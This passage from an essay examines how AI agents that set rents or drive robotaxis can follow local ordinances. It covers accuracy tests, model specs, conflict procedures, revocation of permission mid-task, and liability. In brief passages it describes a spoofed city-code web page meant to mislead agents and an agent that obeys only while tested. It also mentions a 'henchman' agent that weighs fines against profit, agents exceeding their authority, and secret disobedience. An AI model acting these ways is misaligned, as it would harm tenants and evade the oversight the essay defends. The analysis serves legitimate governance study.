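The researchers then checked the disagreements. In many cases STARA had found a provision that the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for those cases raised its accuracy to 92 percent. Some of the remaining mistakes came from failing to retrieve the right provision, and others from misreading it, for instance by confusing two related legal concepts or misinterpreting an exception.

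The gap between STARA and the commercial products suggests that the design of the search matters as much as the model, so a deployer can't assume that its agent reads the law well just because the underlying model is good. Trained lawyers who had six months also left things out, so the fair comparison for an agent is a careful person who sometimes makes mistakes.

Even 92 percent accuracy is too low for an agent that must get many rules right. If ten rules apply to a letting and the agent has a 92 percent chance of reading each one correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is 43 percent. At 99 percent per rule, that chance rises to 90 percent. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably beat these results, but it is unclear by how much, and there seems to be no comparable public test of them on city ordinances.

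Ordinances may be harder for an agent to check than state law. Cities amend them often, and the companies that publish many city codes online may take weeks or months to add a new ordinance. The codes can also be enormous. San Francisco's has about 16 million words, and in 2025 the city attorney used a tool from Stanford researchers to search it for reports that city departments no longer needed to write. The tool found hundreds of required reports. This was a good use of a model that sometimes errs, because city staff reviewed the findings and decided which reports to propose abolishing before anything changed.

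A model that interpreted every ordinance perfectly would still have to establish the right location and confirm that it had the current text. An agent with web access can read the council's minutes or write to the city clerk to help with this. It can also be fooled, because anyone can put up a page that looks like a city code and says that landlords may ignore the rent rules. An agent should therefore give more weight to a text on the city's official site than to one that turned up in a search.

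For the Texas company, the safest method is probably one that doesn't require the agent to interpret ordinances as it works. The company could use a language model to watch for new ordinances wherever it sets rents, have a lawyer confirm what each one requires, and store the result as a setting for every flat in that city. A lawyer could check all 14 local bans on rent-setting software every month. A robotaxi company can do the same with permanent rules, but it doesn't have time to have a lawyer read a dispatcher's message about a fire.

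## What an agent should do when local rules bind, conflict or are unclear

Even when a company knows which rule applies, its agent may earn more by breaking it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should build agents that are loyal to their deployers but refuse illegal actions, even when the people they serve order them.

### Why an agent should obey

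The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that treats legal penalties as one more cost. If banned software would add $200 a month to a flat's rent, and one breach in ten leads to a fine of $1,000 a month, the expected fine is $100 a month. A henchman would therefore use the software, while a law-following agent would obey the ban without comparing the two amounts.

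Human employees often obey the law out of conscience or fear of prison or disgrace. An AI agent has no such fears by default. Fines on its deployer can partly replace those fears, but they work badly when the deployer is a government that courts rarely hold liable. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure how far to extend it to private ones.

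They also argue that law is a more legitimate source for the limits developers have to set on what users can make an agent do. A developer that picks the limits itself imposes the values of a few employees on everyone. Laws come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle what they mean. This argument applies to a city council's ordinances as much as to an act of Congress.

But O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey every law perfectly. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and remark that avoiding murder matters much more than avoiding jaywalking. Breaking most local rules on kerb use, operating hours or rent-setting software is closer to jaywalking, so their proposal leaves open how strictly an agent must follow a town's ordinances. The deployer has to obey those ordinances anyway, so it has good reason to build an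 agent that does too.

### Objections to law-following agents

In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in Cambridge, England. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a worry that agents would enforce the law too perfectly. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators who write a strict rule may expect officials to apply it loosely. This is a good reason to rewrite such rules before agents start to follow them, but a weaker reason to let each company choose which ones its agents break.

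*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that acts which are harmless when a person does them may do harm at the speed and scale of AI. One landlord who asks a neighbour what rent she charges hardly affects the market, but an agent that asks ten thousand landlords might. The paper also points out that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Agents still need to obey existing law, but for these reasons that may not be enough.

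The most serious doubt is whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds the legal side of the proposal workable but warns that an agent might obey during tests and stop when supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will obey. A deployer therefore also needs controls outside the agent.

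### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI has told its models to comply with applicable laws since 2024, when it first published its Model Spec, a description of how they should behave. OpenAI noted in *Introducing the Model Spec* that legality could depend on where the developer and the user are. In the earlier San Francisco example, however, the city's rule applies because of where the flat is, regardless of where the developer and the user are.

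OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained "root" rules that no developer or user could override, and one of their purposes was to avoid violations of law. If two root rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing. OpenAI also said it might adapt its models to local laws and promised to be open about significant changes of that kind.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the new one puts more emphasis on applicable laws at root level. The new version adds a rule that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. However, OpenAI moved the duty to control side effects from root level to a level that users can override.

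Anthropic relies more on judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, it asks Claude to behave as a highly ethical and competent professional would, which includes following relevant laws. It lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, but sets a firmer limit on businesses that deploy Claude, which may not use it for clearly illegal acts against their own users, such as unlawful discrimination. A renter who chats with a letting agent built on Claude is a user, but an applicant whose form the agent screens may not be, and would then depend on Claude's general judgement.

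Neither company appears to have published a procedure for an agent that faces two cities' rules at once.

### A procedure for deployers

A deployer could give its agent these instructions:

1. If a rule clearly applies and is in force, obey it.
2. If several rules apply and you can obey them all, follow the stricter one on each point.
3. If you can't obey them all, ask a person.
4. If a rule is missing or out of date, do only low-stakes things that you can undo.

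Even when a rule is clear, an agent needs to know its exceptions. For example, if an officer waves a robotaxi into a bus lane to let a fire engine pass, the robotaxi will block the engine if it instead obeys a sign against entering the lane. The law usually gives the officer's signal priority over the sign. Where a rule has no written exception but the rule's purpose plainly calls for one, the deployer should decide in advance whether the agent follows the letter or the purpose, rather than leave the decision to each car.

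"Stricter" needs a definition too. One rule may allow messages to tenants from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and another from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m., and neither is stricter overall. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of acts that the two rules permit, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ the acts they require, the agent may do only what is in

*P* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂

and must do everything in

*D* = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂

The agent may therefore send messages only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. The rules conflict if *D* contains an act that is not in *P*, or two acts that the agent can't both perform.

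This step goes wrong when the stricter rule has no legal force. If a Texas city passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi, state law would almost certainly override it. A car that complied anyway would deny passengers a service they have a legal right to use. The agent should combine only rules that bind it in that place. If a rule's validity is disputed, the deployer's lawyers have to decide.

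Two laws truly conflict if, for example, one requires a landlord to delete a rejected applicant's data after 30 days and another requires the landlord to keep it for a year so that auditors can check for bias. OpenAI's 2025 answer to a conflict between root rules is to do nothing. That doesn't work here, because an agent that does nothing keeps the data and so breaks the first law. A better temporary step is to lock the file so that nobody can use it, and to ask a lawyer before the 30 days are up.

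An agent must also recognise that it has a conflict. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a level of autonomy at which an agent acts within set limits and turns to a person when its confidence falls too low. But as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out, AI models are often confident when they are wrong. Deployers should therefore list in advance some questions that always go to a person, however sure the agent is.

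Under the fourth instruction, the agent should become cautious only when it couldn't check the local rules or its last check is too old. Most towns have never made a rule about agents, and private parties may generally do what no law forbids. If "missing" included those towns, the instruction would stop agents almost everywhere.

How often an agent should update its copy of local rules depends on how often the rules change. If each of the 14 local governments with bans on rent-setting software changed its rule every two years on average, a company that checked monthly would have an outdated copy of at least one rule about 25 percent of the time. With daily checks, that would fall to about 1 percent. A robotaxi may need to check for emergency closures every few seconds.

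An act can also be harder to undo than it looks. An agent can withdraw an offer of a flat in a second, but the applicant may already have given notice on their old home. The test should be whether the people affected can return to their previous situation, not whether the software has an undo command.

Deployers can test much of this before an agent starts work, but current tests leave gaps. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and counted how many of 125 legal requirements the tests covered. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry and its rules did best, covering 48.3 percent, so an agent could pass them with about half of the requirements untested. Scenarios built around invented customers covered 33.1 percent. The structured method's advantage over simply asking a model to write the tests was not statistically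 significant after correction.

### When permission ends in the middle of a task

Permission can end while an agent is partway through a task, and stopping immediately may be the most dangerous response. A car that halts in a junction blocks traffic. If an agent stops after taking a tenant's deposit but before signing the lease, the tenant has neither the money nor the flat. The deployer has to plan a fallback for the agent to follow when it can no longer act within its permission.

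Engineers usually want a driverless car to bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. The right place to stop depends on what has happened. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, for example, should have stayed where it was. A fallback that works for one car may fail for a fleet, as happened during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. If 800 cars request help at once and 20 staff need two minutes per request, the last car waits 80 minutes. A company should therefore test its fallback with many cars at once and give each car something safe to do without human help.

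For payments, the agent should check its permission just before the first step it can't reverse, and then either finish the transaction or undo the earlier steps. For example, it could hold a deposit in a separate account until both parties have signed, and return it automatically if either doesn't sign. Lawmakers can help by giving agents time to wind down, as the federal bill on emergency geofences would do for cars leaving a closed area.

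An agent that works through a queue may carry out an old approval after the permission behind it has gone. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system to prevent this. The deployer sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, software keeps updating what the agent may do now, based on current evidence and policy, and numbers each version of the permission. Suppose the agent places an order under version 41, and its trading limit falls while the order is still in a queue. The permission becomes version 42, and a gateway in front of the market rejects the old order, which then needs a new approval.

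Shajari tested the design on a trading agent with a simulated broker, and the gateway rejected outdated orders as intended. The tests used scripted scenarios in one field, so they show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail in a busy company. The gateway also can't recall an order that the market has already accepted. The design suits local rules well because a council vote could change the version number, just as a fall in the trading limit does.

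Delegation makes it more likely that an agent will act on permission that no longer applies. An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which hands part of that to a third. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that if each agent carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding can spread down the whole chain. They want agents to question ambiguous requests and to face stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as making a trade or emailing an outsider. Their paper proposes a framework and doesn't report an experiment, so it has no figures on how much this would help.

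Two rules would cover most local limits. An agent should never give another agent more permission than it has itself, and when its own permission shrinks, every permission it has passed on should shrink too. A message withdrawing permission can still get lost between agents, so the final check is safest in the last system before the act takes effect, such as the bank or the listings website.

### Three cities and an overnight ban

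A hypothetical company uses an agent to let flats in three fictional Californian cities, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has no rule on rent-setting software. Birch bans rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data, so the agent uses only public listings there. At 9.40 p.m. on a Tuesday, Cedar's council bans all rent-setting software. City ordinances in California usually take effect after 30 days, but the council passes this one as an urgency measure, so it takes effect at once.

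If the company's software finds what looks like a ban on a council website at 2 a.m., when no lawyer is available to confirm it, the agent should treat its old rule for Cedar as out of date and stop setting rents there until a lawyer has read the ordinance. In general, software can restrict an agent's permissions on suspicion alone, but a person should confirm any change that expands them. The company would miss only a few hours of rent changes if a report of a ban were false, whereas a false report that a ban had ended could lead to hundreds of breaches.

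| Work under way in Cedar at 2 a.m. | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rent changes queued for 6 a.m. | The gateway rejects them |
| Offers that applicants have not yet accepted | The agent tells the applicants about the delay, and a manager sets each rent |
| Signed leases | The agent leaves them alone, and a lawyer considers whether the ban affects them |
| A half-finished deposit refund | The agent completes it |
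| Viewings and repairs | The agent carries on |
| A listings website's agent that may cut advertised rents by 5 percent | The company's agent withdraws that permission |

Completing the refund matters because California gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit, less any deductions. An agent that stopped all its work in Cedar to obey the new law could miss this legal deadline.

The agent may have changed some rents between 9.40 p.m. and 2 a.m. It should record those changes and report them to a manager, who can reverse them and decide whom to tell. The agent should not quietly alter the dates.

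The agent can keep operating as before in Alder and Birch, whose councils never passed a ban. The company may decide to stop using the software everywhere for simplicity, but the agent should not extend Cedar's ban to other cities itself. The company also should not let the Alder agent calculate rents for Cedar. A manager in Cedar who copies the software's figure each morning would probably be breaking the ban too, even though a person typed the number.

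### Unjust or unlawful rules

Some local rules are illegal. Suppose Cedar ordered landlords to reject applicants of a certain ethnic group. Federal law forbids that, so this counts as a conflict under the procedure above, and the agent should refuse to carry out the order while the deployer's lawyers respond to the city. Most cases are less clear. For example, the company might think, perhaps correctly, that Cedar's software ban violates free speech.

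An agent shouldn't ignore an ordinance just because it has concluded by itself that the ordinance is invalid. A model that misreads the Constitution may repeat the error in thousands of flats on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents acting on unorthodox legal theories could destabilise the legal order. They consider having agents predict how a court would rule instead, with limits on what the prediction may take into account. For instance, an agent may not count on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. This is sensible for a disputed phrase in a valid ordinance, but an agent that predicts a court will strike the ordinance down should tell the deployer, who can sue.

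OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for not letting models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. The company would then be judging morality for a very large number of people.

The strongest argument on the other side is that legal systems sometimes improve because people break bad laws, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. But people can often challenge a law without breaking it. In the 1910s, Louisville, Kentucky, barred Black people from moving into homes on mostly white blocks. William Warley, a Black civil rights leader, agreed to buy a plot on such a block on condition that he could legally live there, then declined to pay because the ordinance forbade him to. The seller, Charles Buchanan, sued as planned, and the US Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in 1917 without Warley having to move in. A letting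 company could bring a similar test case today while its agent kept obeying the rule.

That answer is inadequate where a law orders a grave wrong and no court will overturn it. An agent that helped to enforce Louisville's ordinance for years while lawyers argued would have done harm. It should at least be able to refuse openly to take part, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude when Claude objects to a task. Open refusal leaves the decision with people who can find another way or change the law. If the agent disobeyed secretly, it would take that decision from them, and if its moral judgement was poor, nobody would know until the damage was done.

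### How breaches come to light

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The state's DMV also requires companies to report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, which can reveal problems that no officer saw.

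A notice is most useful as evidence about the software that drives the whole fleet. Fifty notices in a month are less alarming if the fleet drove five million miles, because that is one for every 100,000 miles. Regulators should compare that rate with the rate for human drivers under similar enforcement, and look for the same mistake in several notices. Ten cars that fail to yield in the same way probably share a fault, and the DMV can restrict the fleet until the company fixes it.

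A robotaxi can be identified by its number plate, but an AI letting agent may write to tenants under a human first name that identifies nobody. O'Keefe and colleagues mention "agent IDs", credentials that could certify that an agent meets a minimum standard of obeying the law. Government agents could then refuse to deal with agents that lacked one. A city could more simply require every message to carry a registration number linked to the deployer's name. An agent that does well on a test may still break the law later, and the deployer's name would give the tenant someone to complain about.

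To investigate the complaint, the city would also need a record of what the agent did, which version of the rule it was using and who approved the action. The deployer keeps that record and may be tempted to change it, so a copy held by an outside party would be more reliable. Some people will give an agent a false location to escape a local rule, and they should bear much of the blame for the resulting breach.

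### Who is liable

The deployer is usually held responsible for what its agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

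A deployer may be liable for an agent's mistakes even if it bought the agent from someone else. In a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal found that an agent had missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable. This gives banks a strong reason to test what they buy, but a small landlord may have no way to test an AI letting agent. American courts have begun to consider whether suppliers can be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant sue Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him.

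Liability is harder to assign when an agent does something that nobody asked for. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company only with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. If the agents commit fraud in pursuit of an innocent goal, prosecutors may struggle to show that the founder intended it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses the law on human agents to identify harms that designers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority, but argues against applying that law directly to AI agents because they are still software.

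O'Keefe and colleagues would put legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person. Critics at the Cambridge workshop feared that this would draw attention away from the developers. The fear is reasonable, because an agent with no property can't compensate a tenant. A duty on the agent would be useful mainly as a standard for judging the companies behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues report one proposal from the workshop to judge the conduct of both the agent and the developer, and to demand less care of the developer the more reasonably the agent behaved.

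Insurance may weaken the effect of any liability rule. If insurers can't tell a careful deployer from a careless one, both pay the same premium and neither gains much by taking more care. O'Keefe and colleagues note that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Insurers of letting agents could do better if deployers kept records like those described above and shared them.

Suppose the company in Cedar had missed the ban for a month. The tenants would claim against both the owners and the company, who would then argue over how their contract divided the liability. The company might try to recover its loss from a supplier that had promised to watch for new ordinances. If the city's official data had still shown no ban, the fairest result would be no fine.
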